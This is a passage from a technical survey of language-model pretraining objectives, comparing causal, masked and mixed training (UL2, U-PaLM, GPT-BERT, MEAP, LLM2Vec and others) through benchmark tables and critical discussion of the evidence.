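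| A | none | 100% | 69.3 | 6.5 |
| C | 3, 8, 12 | 14% | 71.9 | 4.1 |
| K | 3, 8, 12 | 0% | 73.7 | 2.6 |
| D | 3, 8, 12, 32 | 11% | 71.0 | 10.6 |
| E | 3, 8, 32, 64 | 11% | 73.1 | 10.4 |
| F | 3, 8, 64 | 17% | 70.6 | 11.5 |
| J | 3, 8, 64 | 50% | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| L | 3, 8, 64 | 0% | 70.1 | 7.3 |

Of the twelve variants, K, which has short spans and no S-denoiser, has the best finetuned score and the worst one-example XSum score. Variant C differs from K only in having an S-denoiser, which lowers the finetuned SuperGLUE score by 1.8 points and raises the XSum score by 1.5. The same trade-off between finetuning and prompting therefore appears within a single family of objectives with the architecture fixed.

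The trade-off is not strict, though. With spans of up to 64 tokens, dropping the S-denoiser (from F to L) lowered the XSum score by 4.2 points and did not improve the finetuned score. Long spans had a larger effect on XSum than the S-denoiser did. Adding spans of 32 tokens to variant C raised its XSum score from 4.1 to 10.6 and lowered its finetuned score by 0.9. Prompted summaries seem to require training on generating long stretches of text, whether or not those stretches come at the end. Variant E came close to the best scores on both tests.

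Differences of one or two points between variants may not mean much. Variant F uses the same span lengths and masking rates as the standard UL2 mixture, and its prompted scores match the paper's scores for UL2. But its finetuned SuperGLUE score is 70.6, compared with 73.1 for UL2 in the main results. If the lower figure is right, UL2 scored below the T5-like model (72.0) at this size, as it did at 1 billion parameters.

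The mode markers helped less than the idea behind them suggests. In a test after 7 billion tokens of pretraining, UL2 scored 13.2 on one-example XSum (on a more lenient measure of overlap) without a marker, 13.5 with the R marker, 11.6 with S and 8.9 with X. R barely improved the score, while S lowered it and X cut it by about a third. R is also the marker for short gaps, which one wouldn't choose for writing a summary. On SuperGLUE, the choice of marker made almost no difference.

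### UL2 at 20 billion parameters

The largest UL2 model is an encoder-decoder with 20 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of C4. At this size, the prompted scores are well above the floor, so the comparison is more informative. The table compares UL2's SuperGLUE scores with those of other Google models.

| Model | Pretraining objective | SuperGLUE, finetuned | SuperGLUE, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
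| ST-MoE 32B | Span corruption | 93.2 | 47.6 |
| T5 11B | Span corruption | 89.9 | 52.5 |
| UL2 20B | Mixture of denoisers | 90.7 | 63.0 |
| PaLM 8B | CLM | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| PaLM 540B | CLM | 92.6 | 78.8 |

ST-MoE has the best finetuned score in the table and the worst zero-shot score, which makes it the most extreme example of the trade-off. It has 269 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so it needs about as much computation as an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. UL2 needed roughly the same computation as PaLM 8B, a causal decoder. It comes within a point of PaLM 8B in zero-shot prompting and scores 7.3 points higher after finetuning. On XSum with one example, UL2 also scored slightly higher than PaLM 8B, 8.6 against 7.9 on a stricter measure of overlap.

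This comparison is the best evidence for the mixture, but it isn't controlled. UL2 has two and a half times as many parameters as PaLM 8B, as well as a bidirectional encoder and different training data. Any of these could account for part of the finetuning lead.

The claim that UL2 beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in zero-shot prompting depends on one task. GPT-3's average of 61.2 includes a score of 0.0 on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would score 50, so the zero most likely reflects answers in an unusable format. On the other seven tasks, GPT-3 averages 70.0 and UL2 averages 64.9.

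Most of UL2's advantage over span corruption disappeared after multitask finetuning. Before finetuning, UL2 scored 39.2 on MMLU without examples in the prompt, compared with 27.5 for an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that had some extra training in language modelling. After finetuning on the FLAN tasks, UL2 scored 55.7 with examples in the prompt, and a T5 model finetuned in the same way scored 55.1. Averaged over MMLU and BBH, with and without written reasoning, UL2 led by only 49.1 to 47.6, even though it had almost twice as many parameters. In the BigScience experiments, multitask finetuning also lifted a span-corruption encoder-decoder from near chance to the top score. A developer who already plans to do multitask finetuning therefore has less to gain from mixing pretraining objectives.

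### Adding the mixture to a finished model

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, and a trained CLM model may need only a little extra training to learn to fill gaps. Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* using PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters and had been trained on 780 billion tokens. They trained it on another 1.3 billion tokens (0.16% more) from the same data. The extra training, which produced U-PaLM, took five days on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

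The team simplified the mixture to 50% prefix language modelling, 25% ordinary span corruption and 25% extreme span corruption. They also replaced PaLM's causal mask with a prefix mask.

| Test | PaLM 540B | U-PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| 21 difficult BIG-Bench tasks, 5 examples | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| MMLU, 5 examples | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| BBH, with written reasoning | 44.8 | 49.6 |
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | 54.9 | 58.5 |
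| Four commonsense tasks, zero-shot | 83.7 | 84.9 |

U-PaLM did better than PaLM on 21 of 26 standard language tasks with zero or one example, and on 19 of the 21 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of unusual tests. It scored lower on the other two, which test the logical order of events (86.5 against 92.3) and the meaning of proverbs (87.5 against 91.2). One of the larger gains was in judging whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. Accuracy on that task rose from 55.3 to 67.0, and even the 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM beat the largest PaLM. Tay, Wei and colleagues attribute this to the bidirectional attention.

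Performance after finetuning also improved. On SuperGLUE, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 83.4 to 86.1 and the 62-billion-parameter model's from 89.5 to 91.4. These smaller models received proportionally more extra training than the largest one, and for the 62-billion-parameter model it added about 1% more computation. The comparison did not include a finetuned 540-billion-parameter model.

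U-PaLM improved at both finetuning and prompting, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the idea that better finetuning performance must make prompting worse. Artetxe and colleagues found that removing a causal mask just before finetuning hurt performance, but a short period of training under the new mask was evidently enough for PaLM to adapt.

The cause of the gains is less clear. The main experiments don't include a run that trained PaLM with CLM for the same number of extra steps and on the same learning rate schedule. In that schedule, the rate fell steadily to a very low level. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training often improves a model by itself, although Tay, Wei and colleagues found that a low constant rate worked about equally well. The objective and the attention mask also changed together, so the U-PaLM results don't show how much of the gain came from gap-filling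 and how much came from reading the prompt in both directions.

The extra training enabled U-PaLM to fill gaps in the middle of a text, which more CLM would have been unlikely to do. Given a list of steps with a gap marker in the middle, PaLM ignored the marker and continued the list, while U-PaLM filled in the missing step. The evidence consists of individual examples, without scores.

### What other teams found

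The mixture did worse when researchers outside Google tried it on decoders. In *CodeGen2*, Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1 billion parameters to write programs, using a prefix mask and the original UL2 mixture, including its markers. On HumanEval, which measures how often a model's first attempt at writing a short program from a description works, the UL2 model scored 9 points below one trained with CLM.

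Nijkamp and colleagues blamed the small amount of intact text in the mixture. They raised the share of S-denoising from 14% to 50% and shortened the average prefix from 75% of the text to 50%, which consistently improved HumanEval scores. This made one in four tokens a target in plain continuation, up from one in 28. The original experiments with the mixture had favoured a small share of S-denoising, around 20%, but did not include writing programs.

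The same study compared a causal and a prefix mask on one mixture of CLM and span corruption:

| Test | Causal mask | Prefix mask |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, zero-shot | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| XSum, one example | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| BoolQ, finetuned | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| Finding defects in code, finetuned | 63.5 | 64.0 |

The prefix mask slightly improved results after finetuning but made generation slightly worse, so mixing the objectives did not remove the trade-off. Even after finetuning, the 1-billion-parameter prefix model did worse than RoBERTa-Large on SuperGLUE and CodeBERT on code, though both encoders are much smaller. Nijkamp and colleagues settled on a causal decoder trained with causal language modelling on half of the texts and span corruption on the rest. They dropped the mode markers, which had made no notable difference.

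They also tried fill-in-the-middle training, which had not reduced performance in experiments by Bavarian and colleagues. In their own experiments, it lowered the HumanEval score by about 1 point. They left open whether a more careful implementation would avoid this loss.

A later version of UL2 for decoders moved in the same direction. *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (2023) describes its mixture as 60% CLM, 20% prefix language modelling and 20% span corruption. The original had no pure CLM. *Birdie* (Blouir, Smith and colleagues, 2024) attributes the later version to members of the UL2 team. Around three-quarters of the tokens in the later mixture carry a loss, compared with 31% in the original.

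Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, tested the mixture in a much longer run. Their decoder has 8 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion of them for each token. It learned quickly at first on a UL2 mixture with 50% prefix language modelling, but later its progress slowed almost to a halt. After 780 billion tokens the team went back to CLM. They suspect that filling gaps is too easy for a model to keep learning from it after that much training. For their next model, they used UL2 only for the first 50 billion of 200 billion tokens.

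That account is plausible but untested, because the team did not train a second model with CLM from the beginning. They also cut the share of program code in the data when they changed the objective. UL2 had done better in an earlier trial with a 0.65-billion-parameter model, but that trial compared it only with prefix language modelling, and the difference was small, with 1.4% of TriviaQA answers correct against 0.0%.

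Blouir and colleagues tried a broader mixture called Birdie. Besides CLM, prefix language modelling and span corruption, it includes tasks such as copying a passage and putting shuffled words back in order. A small second network adjusts the proportions during training. They trained two transformers with 1.4 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens, one with this mixture and a prefix mask and the other with CLM. Before instruction tuning, the CLM model scored slightly higher on 21 standard tasks, 39.9 to 38.5. After instruction tuning, the mixture model's responses contained the right answer to 76.1% of questions about a passage, compared with 63.6% for the CLM model. The mixture slightly lowered scores on general tests but made the model much better at finding information in a given text, though the prefix mask may explain part of that improvement.

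They tested UL2 itself only on a state space model, which compresses its input into a fixed-size memory. UL2 did not help the model look up phone numbers in a long directory, whereas the Birdie mixture did. So a mixture's value depends on whether its tasks exercise the skill in question, not just on how varied they are.

Denoiser mixtures still appear in recent work. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists them among the alternatives to next-token prediction, and Google used UL2 in 2025 for some of the encoder-decoders it converted from Gemma 2.

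## Training one network with both causal and bidirectional masks

UL2 varies what a model predicts, but the model keeps the same attention mask throughout. Another approach changes the mask along with the objective, so that one set of weights works as a causal decoder on some texts and as an encoder on others. UniLM did this in 2019. *GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) combined ordinary CLM with a slightly altered form of MLM in a model called GPT-BERT.

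### Predicting a hidden token one position early

If one network were trained on both CLM and ordinary MLM, its output layer would have to predict the next token in some texts and the token at the current position in others. Masked next-token prediction (MNTP) removes this conflict by predicting each masked token from the output at the position before it.

The table shows this for "The bank was steep", with one token per word and "bank" hidden in the masked version.

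| Position | Causal input | CLM target | Masked input | Ordinary MLM target | MNTP target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | The | (start) | – | – |
| 1 | The | bank | The | – | bank |
| 2 | bank | was | (mask) | bank | – |
| 3 | was | steep | was | – | – |
| 4 | steep | (end) | steep | – | – |

In "The bank was steep", CLM and MNTP both predict "bank" at position 1. That position can attend only to the start marker and "The" under CLM, but also to "was steep" under MNTP. Ordinary MLM would predict "bank" at position 2, where CLM predicts "was".

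The CLM loss stays the same. If pₖ is the model's output at position k, the MNTP loss is

L(MNTP) = −Σₖ log pₖ(xₖ₊₁ | x̃)

where k runs only over positions just before a hidden token and x̃ is the corrupted text.

The shift doesn't limit what a network can represent. Samuel and Charpentier prove that for any bidirectional transformer, another can produce the same outputs one position earlier. Their construction adds an attention step in which each position copies the result from its right neighbour. The first word needs a start marker in front of it because its prediction is made at the position before it. The proof doesn't show that the shifted solution is as easy to learn as the original.

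GPT-BERT uses two copies of the training data, one for each objective. Every batch contains a fixed ratio of causal rows, which use a causal mask, to masked rows, which have hidden tokens and bidirectional attention. The loss covers every token in a causal row but only the hidden tokens in a masked row, and the share of tokens hidden falls from 30% to 15% during training. With 15 masked rows for each causal one, the causal rows make up 6% of the text but provide 18% of the supervised tokens at the start of training and 31% at the end.

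### GPT-BERT in the BabyLM Challenge

Charpentier and Samuel tested the idea in BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters while learning a language. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. Their models had 119 million and 30 million parameters.

GPT-BERT won both tracks in 2024. In the larger one, it scored 86.1 on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, and 81.5 on a selection of finetuned GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. LTG-BERT, the masked model whose design it builds on, scored 85.3 and 77.9. The organisers concluded in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) that combining the objectives clearly beats the single-objective baselines. But GPT-BERT also had a modified architecture and a different mix of training text, and Charpentier and Samuel think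 its lead over the official baselines may come mostly from longer training.

Their experiments with the ratio are better evidence. They trained models with only causal rows, only masked rows, and mixtures from 15 causal rows per masked row to the reverse. They then tested each model with bidirectional attention and with a causal mask:

- With bidirectional attention, mostly masked mixtures did best. Seven masked rows per causal row gave the best scores on BLiMP and LAMBADA, and 15 gave the best score on MNLI after finetuning. The masked-only model shared first place only in predicting held-out text.
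- With a causal mask, the best models had one or three masked rows per causal row. They beat the causal-only model even at predicting text from left to right, the task on which it had spent all its training.

The mixtures therefore beat each pure objective on the tasks that suit that objective, but the ratio that achieves this differs between the two. Charpentier and Samuel chose 15 masked rows per causal row for the competition, which favours bidirectional use.

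A little masked training was enough to make bidirectional attention useful. A model trained with one masked row in 16 scored 4.2 points higher on BLiMP and 33.3 points higher on LAMBADA than the causal-only model when both used bidirectional attention. (This version of LAMBADA reveals the number of tokens in the missing word, so its scores aren't comparable with ordinary LAMBADA scores.) On MNLI, finetuning without the causal mask improved the causal-only model by 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs. The gain was 1.2 points with one masked row in 16 and more than 3 points in models with more masked training. Artetxe and colleagues also found that a network has to learn to use bidirectional attention during pretraining, although their CLM models lost about 8 points without the causal mask.

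The evidence on in-context learning is thin. Charpentier and Samuel gave the models 20 labelled examples of a sentiment task on which always choosing the more common label scores 51.8%. With a causal mask, both models trained on a single objective fell below that score, while the mixtures beat it by 0.5 to 5.7 points. The best mixture had three causal rows per masked row, a much larger causal share than in the mixture that did best after finetuning. Its accuracy was still only about 57%, and without a score for prompts without examples, we can't tell how much the examples helped.

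### Gains from repeated data

The 100-million-word model trained for 15,625 steps of about 2 million tokens each, or 31 billion tokens in all. At 1.4 tokens per word, that is more than 200 passes over the corpus. The smaller model made about a thousand passes over its own corpus. A purely causal model would probably overfit on this schedule, though some dropout would slow this. With 15 masked rows per causal row, the larger model trains on each text from left to right only about 14 times. The mixture's lead under a causal mask could therefore be due to the causal baseline overfitting on repeated text.

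Later experiments by Samuel and Charpentier separate these effects by training 470-million-parameter models with different numbers of passes over the data. They replaced MLM with masked diffusion, still shifted by one position, and assigned each of 256 processors to one objective. The table shows zero-shot averages over nine tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. For each number of passes, the mixture shown is the one that scored best.

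| Passes over the data | Causal share of the mixture | Causal mask: mixture | Causal mask: CLM only | Bidirectional: mixture | Bidirectional: masked only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63/64 | 26.9 | 26.1 | – | – |
| 32 | 3/4 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 25.3 | 21.4 |
| 128 | 1/8 | 19.1 | 9.4 | 23.0 | 21.0 |

Under a causal mask, the mixture leads by 9.7 points after 128 passes but by only 0.8 after one. Part of the 0.8 must come from picking the best of several mixtures. Samuel and Charpentier also call the differences between pure CLM and mostly causal mixtures negligible when the data is not heavily repeated. So when text is plentiful, masked rows add little or nothing to a model's causal performance, and most of GPT-BERT's advantage over a causal-only model probably came from training on a small corpus in more ways.

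The lead over the masked-only model grows as repetition falls, so it must have a different cause, most likely the masked model's shortage of training signal.

Samuel and Charpentier recommend using masked training for about 1/64 of the total when a model makes at most 16 passes over its data. For more than 32 passes, they recommend enough masked training to limit the causal objective to about 16 passes. Their training code counted the causal loss twice, an error they later corrected in the formula, so masked training had less weight in these runs than its nominal share.

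The models also learned to combine the two masks without training on a prefix mask. Reading the question bidirectionally and scoring the answer from left to right raised the mixture's average from 26.9 to 27.9 after one pass, and from 23.9 to 25.0 after 32. The much smaller GPT-BERT showed only slight signs of this ability. For a developer with plenty of text, the benefit of mixing is therefore that the model can also use bidirectional attention, with almost no loss in causal performance. All these tests were zero-shot, so it is still unknown whether such a model also finetunes better.

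### BabyLM after a limit on repetition

The BabyLM organisers noticed in 2024 that more passes over the data improved results, which favoured teams with more computing power, so from 2025 they limited training to ten passes. For that year's baselines, they trained GPT-BERT with 6%, 50% and 94% masked data (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The winners included a diffusion language model.

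According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a purely masked model won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track. The choice of which tokens to mask changes during its training. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) compares it with the mostly masked GPT-BERT. It scored higher on BLiMP (71.4 to 70.4) and on tracking which objects are in which box (44.2 to 40.0), but lower on a set of additional grammar tests (59.2 to 63.7). Its largest gain was in turning invented adjectives into nouns the way people do (34.0 to 2.7). The overall ranking is not very trustworthy, since the same team found that a model trained incorrectly by accident got a higher total than any of these. Still, a better choice of masked tokens can evidently help as much as a small share of causal rows.

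*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that encoders also won all three tracks there, though 13 of the 18 entries were BERT-like and a decoder came third overall. GPT-BERT remains the official baseline in the English competition, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces a version of it for a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

Fan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Looped GPT-BERT*, retested the ratio under the ten-pass limit, with 7.5 million words. Their 30-million-parameter model scored 70.5 on BLiMP with three causal rows per masked row, and 63.8 with equal numbers. Charpentier and Samuel had found that more masked rows helped under a causal mask, but they repeated their data far more. Samuel and Charpentier's results predict this difference, since a model trained for only ten passes has little need of masked rows to prevent memorising. Fan and colleagues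 also report only causal evaluation scores for GPT-BERT, which should favour the mixture with more causal rows.

The equal mixture did better at tracking objects in boxes, 38.7 against 22.9. Fan and colleagues suggest that masked training helps a model combine information from several places in a text, but their looped models, which reuse four layers up to 12 times to save parameters, don't support this. Those models scored between 13 and 18 with the equal mixture, and one scored 28.7 with the causal mixture. Guessing among the five answers would score 20. Each result comes from a single run.

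The final looped model has 12 million parameters and uses the causal mixture. It nearly matched the 31-million-parameter, mostly causal GPT-BERT on BLiMP (71.2 against 71.7) but trailed it on finetuned tasks (62.6 against 65.1). Fan and colleagues did not train a purely causal or purely masked version, so their study shows how the ratio matters within a mixture but not whether mixing helps.

BabyLM provides little evidence about few-shot prompting. Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing its finetuned tasks with prompted ones but found that models trained on so little data don't learn reliably in context. They cite earlier evidence that induction heads form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

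### NorMistral-11B

NorMistral-11B, introduced in *Small Languages, Big Models* (Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), is the largest of GPT-BERT's successors trained with this kind of mixture. Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues started from Mistral-Nemo-12B, a causal model, gave it a new tokenizer, and trained it on 250 billion tokens, mainly to improve its Norwegian and Northern Sámi. They used 90% CLM and only 10% MNTP to keep the training close to the model's original objective.

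An early comparison with purely causal training showed no overall gain:

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Causal only | 90% causal, 10% MNTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a passage | 1 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Sentiment | 16 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Norwegian quiz questions | 0 | 59.0 | 55.4 |
| Translation from English | 16 | 58.8 | 58.2 |

The averages are 67.7 and 67.6. The differences on individual tasks are hard to interpret because scores varied a lot during training. On the passage task, the mixed model's scores at successive checkpoints ranged from 66.2 to 76.7, a much wider spread than the 2.3-point gap in the table. The mixed scores match those of the model after 10,000 of its 60,000 steps, or about 42 billion tokens.

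Samuel and colleagues expected a gain based on GPT-BERT and suggest that the mixed phase was too short compared with Mistral's original causal training. Another possible explanation is that they repeated no text more than 16 times, so there was little overfitting for the masked rows to prevent in a causal model. We would expect this result from the 470-million-parameter experiments.

The mixture may have helped with finetuning. On the passage task, the finished model scored 90.4 when finetuned with a causal mask and 92.2 with a prefix mask, while prompting with eight examples reached only 79.6. Training only a small number of added weights gave 89.9 and 91.3. Reading the passage in both directions added 1.4 to 1.8 points without extra compute. But the team didn't finetune a causal-only model with a prefix mask, and ordinary causal decoders also gained from that switch in experiments by Zhang,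 Cheng and colleagues, so it's unclear whether the 10% of masked training was necessary.

### Hiding input tokens under a causal mask

Mask-enhanced autoregressive prediction (MEAP) hides some input tokens, as masked language modeling does, but keeps the causal mask throughout. In *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction*, Zhuang, Jia and colleagues (2025) replace 15% of the input tokens with mask tokens and train the model to predict every next token, hidden or not. If "bank" is hidden in "The bank was steep", the model still predicts "bank" from "The" alone, and then predicts "steep" from "The (mask) was". The model never sees the text after a hidden token when predicting it, so MEAP provides neither bidirectional attention nor bidirectional context.

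The team trained pairs of 1.1-billion-parameter models, one with hidden tokens and one without, on up to 200 billion tokens. It then extended the models to longer inputs and tested them on finding a stated fact in a text of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Training tokens | CLM | MEAP |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 65.9 | 80.2 |
| 60 billion | 52.8 | 85.8 |
| 200 billion | 87.1 | 98.2 |

MEAP scored higher than the baseline at every stage, though the baseline's drop at 60 billion tokens suggests the test is noisy. MEAP was also better at answering questions from 10 or 20 documents, regardless of where the relevant document appeared, and scored 6.6 points higher on average at combining several facts from a long text.

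The gain was much smaller on seven ordinary zero-shot tasks. Zhuang and colleagues report averages of 47.8 for MEAP and 46.2 for CLM, but the individual CLM scores average 46.8, so the gain is 1.0 point rather than 1.6. Nearly all of it comes from BoolQ. MEAP's benefit, much like the Birdie mixture's, seems to lie in finding information in the input.

Zhuang and colleagues propose that hidden tokens attract little attention, which teaches the model to concentrate on fewer, more useful positions. In one example about the Eiffel Tower, the MEAP model gave 34.5% of its attention to the words containing the answer, compared with 9.4% for the ordinary model, but a single example is weak support for a general mechanism. The result also seems at odds with the higher perplexity of Artetxe and colleagues' hybrid objective, which hid a similar share of tokens. The two may be compatible, because Zhuang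 and colleagues mainly compared task performance, not perplexity, and a model could predict ordinary text slightly worse while retrieving facts from it better.

Zhuang and colleagues also used masking to finetune existing models. Each training example appears twice in one input, first intact and then with 10% of its answer tokens hidden. Llama 3 8B finetuned this way reached 37.3% accuracy on questions about 20 documents, compared with 25.6% for ordinary finetuning, which made twice as many passes over the data to equalise the number of tokens. The gain was 8.9 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.6 for Qwen2.5 14B. The repetition may matter more than the masking here. Because the intact copy comes first, the model can fill the gaps by looking back and copying, which is direct practice in retrieving text. A comparison with two intact copies would help to separate the effects,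 but they compared MEAP only with ordinary finetuning on single copies. They also didn't compare their models with encoders on classification, so the results provide little evidence about whether MEAP closes the finetuning gap.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published study seems to have trained causal, masked and mixed versions of the same network from scratch with billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. Samuel and Charpentier's models have the most similar design, but they are about 17 times smaller than LLaDA and were trained on about 70 times less text. NorMistral is large enough, but its training started from a pretrained causal model.

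Samuel and Charpentier expect their results to hold in larger models. They argue that overfitting depends on data repetition rather than model size, and that a larger network has more capacity for two modes of operation. The second argument is plausible but untested for this mixture. In Artetxe and colleagues' hybrid, the performance loss from masking did not shrink as models grew, but that hybrid used the same corrupted text for both tasks, whereas GPT-BERT leaves the text in its causal rows intact.

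The experiment would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training three models with LLaDA's 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 20 times the compute used for NorMistral's additional training. To test the trade-off, the team would have to finetune all three models with each attention mask and prompt them with and without examples. None of the studies of mixed masks has yet run this combination of tests.

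## Converting a pretrained model from one objective to the other

Unlike a mixed training run, which a developer has to plan from the start, conversion begins with a finished model. This is useful because nearly all large language models are causal decoders. The developer keeps the weights, switches the attention mask and continues pretraining on the other objective. The network stays the same, except that the developer adds a mask token if the vocabulary lacks one. The model needs the continued pretraining to adapt to the new mask. When Artetxe and colleagues removed the causal mask from a model just before finetuning, its score fell by about 8 points, whereas PaLM adapted to a prefix mask with only 0.16% more pretraining.

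### Converting in both directions

Wang and colleagues converted the 4.8-billion-parameter decoders from the BigScience comparison in both directions. They first took the non-causal decoder trained with span corruption, gave it a causal mask and switched it to CLM. The converted model needed another 105 billion tokens to match the loss of a causal decoder trained from scratch on 168 billion. They then converted the causal decoder to span corruption with a prefix mask. This took about 51 billion tokens and was 3.3 times faster than training from scratch.

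The number of supervised tokens probably explains much of the difference. Before conversion, the causal decoder had trained on more than five times as many of these tokens as the span-corruption model, so it had learned more that could transfer to the new objective. It then needed only about 9 billion supervised tokens to adapt.

A developer who pretrains with CLM and then converts a copy of the model can get both a causal model and a span-corruption model for 1.3 times the compute of training one. These are two specialised models with separate weights, so conversion doesn't by itself combine their strengths in a single model.

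A lower loss does not guarantee better test scores, so Wang and colleagues also put the converted model through multitask finetuning. They compared it with causal decoders with the same total pretraining, 219 billion tokens. The last row of the table shows the non-causal decoder trained with span corruption from the beginning.

| Pretraining | Mask during multitask finetuning | EAI-Eval | T0-Eval |
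|---|---|---|---|
| CLM, 219B tokens | Causal | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| CLM, 219B tokens | Prefix | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| CLM, 168B, then span corruption, 51B | Prefix | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| Span corruption, 168B tokens | Prefix | 51.0 | 55.2 |

The converted model beats the ordinary causal decoder on both suites. But on EAI-Eval, giving the causal decoder a prefix mask for finetuning works equally well, so only the 2.9-point lead on T0-Eval is clear evidence for continued training on span corruption. The converted model roughly matches the model trained on span corruption throughout, but trails the encoder-decoder trained on span corruption, which scored 60.6 on T0-Eval.

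### LLM2Vec

Most later conversions turn a causal decoder into a text encoder, and the usual recipe comes from *LLM2Vec*. It has three steps:

1. Replace the causal mask with bidirectional attention.
2. Train the model with MNTP, which keeps each prediction one position early, as in CLM.
3. Train the model to produce good embeddings with SimCSE. The model processes each sentence twice, with different random parts of the network switched off. Training pulls the two embeddings together and pushes them away from those of other sentences. This is a form of contrastive training.

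The second and third steps each ran for 1,000 training iterations. For a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, the second step took 100 minutes and the third took three hours. The training text came from Wikipedia, which the models had presumably already seen in pretraining, so any improvement should come from learning to use the new attention pattern rather than from new knowledge. The table gives average scores on the 56 MTEB datasets for models that were not finetuned on labelled data.

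| Model | Causal mask | Mask removed, no training | After MNTP | After MNTP and SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | 35.1 | – | 41.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.5 | – | 45.7 | 55.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.0 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 56.2 |

Removing the causal mask from Llama 3 lowered its score by 13 points, and a short period of MNTP training then raised it above the original score. Adding SimCSE improved all four models by more than the first two steps combined. On tasks that label individual words, however, adding SimCSE gave lower scores than MNTP alone.

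A BERT model trained with SimCSE scored 45.5 on the same datasets, well below all four converted decoders. But BERT is much smaller and was trained on far less text, so a fair comparison with encoders would require models of the same size and training. The experiment does show that conversion is effective and takes little compute.

### Thirty-eight models trained on the same text

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, compared causal and masked language modeling (MLM) using 38 models of 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters. All trained on the same English web text in the same order. A full run took 42,000 steps and covered about 100 billion tokens without repeating any. The MLM runs masked between 20% and 50% of tokens.

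The team finetuned the models on 12 datasets in four groups: classifying texts, labelling names, finding answers in a passage, and retrieving documents. For each combination of model and dataset, they tried six learning rates with five random seeds each, for a total of more than 15,000 finetuning runs. The table compares CLM with MLM at 40% masking.

| Task group | 210M, MLM | 210M, CLM | 610M, MLM | 610M, CLM | 1B, MLM | 1B, CLM |
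|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 84.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Labelling names | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Finding answers | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

MLM is clearly better at classification and question answering, while the two objectives are about level on named-entity recognition. But these results exaggerate MLM's advantage, because every model used bidirectional attention during finetuning. The CLM models had never used it and had at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples to adapt. On MNLI, the 1-billion-parameter CLM model scored 71.9, below the 74.6 of the 210-million-parameter one. More parameters should not make a model worse at this task, so the switch from causal to bidirectional attention is a likely cause. The MLM model's lead on MNLI was 12.5 points, compared with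 1.9 for the largest Ettin pair.

The ReCoRD dataset also inflates the gap in question answering. The 610-million-parameter CLM model scored 0.4 on it and the MLM model 39.9, so the CLM model had not learned the task at all. ReCoRD accounts for almost two-thirds of the difference between the two models on the question-answering datasets.

CLM models learned faster at first. The table follows the 610-million-parameter models through pretraining.

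| Pretraining steps | Tokens | Classification, MLM | Classification, CLM | Retrieval, MLM | Retrieval, CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12B | 72.5 | 78.6 | 54.5 | 65.2 |
| 10,000 | 24B | 81.4 | 80.6 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| 20,000 | 47B | 85.6 | 82.7 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| 40,000 | 95B | 86.4 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 76.1 |

Supervised tokens account for most of this early lead. At a masking rate of 40%, an MLM model needs 5,000 steps to learn from as many tokens as a CLM model does in 2,000. After 2,000 steps, the CLM model scored 73.6 on classification and 47.8 on retrieval. The MLM model's scores after 5,000 steps were 72.5 and 54.5, so with equal numbers of supervised tokens, CLM's lead in classification nearly disappears and its lead in retrieval reverses. (The match is imperfect, because the CLM model had only just finished the warm-up phase, in which the learning rate is still rising.)

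CLM models were also easier to finetune. Their scores depended less on the learning rate, so a developer would need fewer trial runs to find a good one.

### Starting with CLM and finishing with MLM

CLM's early lead suggests using it first and then switching to MLM. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this with the 610-million-parameter model by splitting a fixed number of training steps between the two objectives. Every mixed model ended with MLM, so it had already been trained with bidirectional attention before finetuning, which makes the comparison with pure MLM much fairer.

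| CLM steps, then MLM steps | Classification | Labelling names | Finding answers | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 42,000 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 10,000, then 32,000 | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
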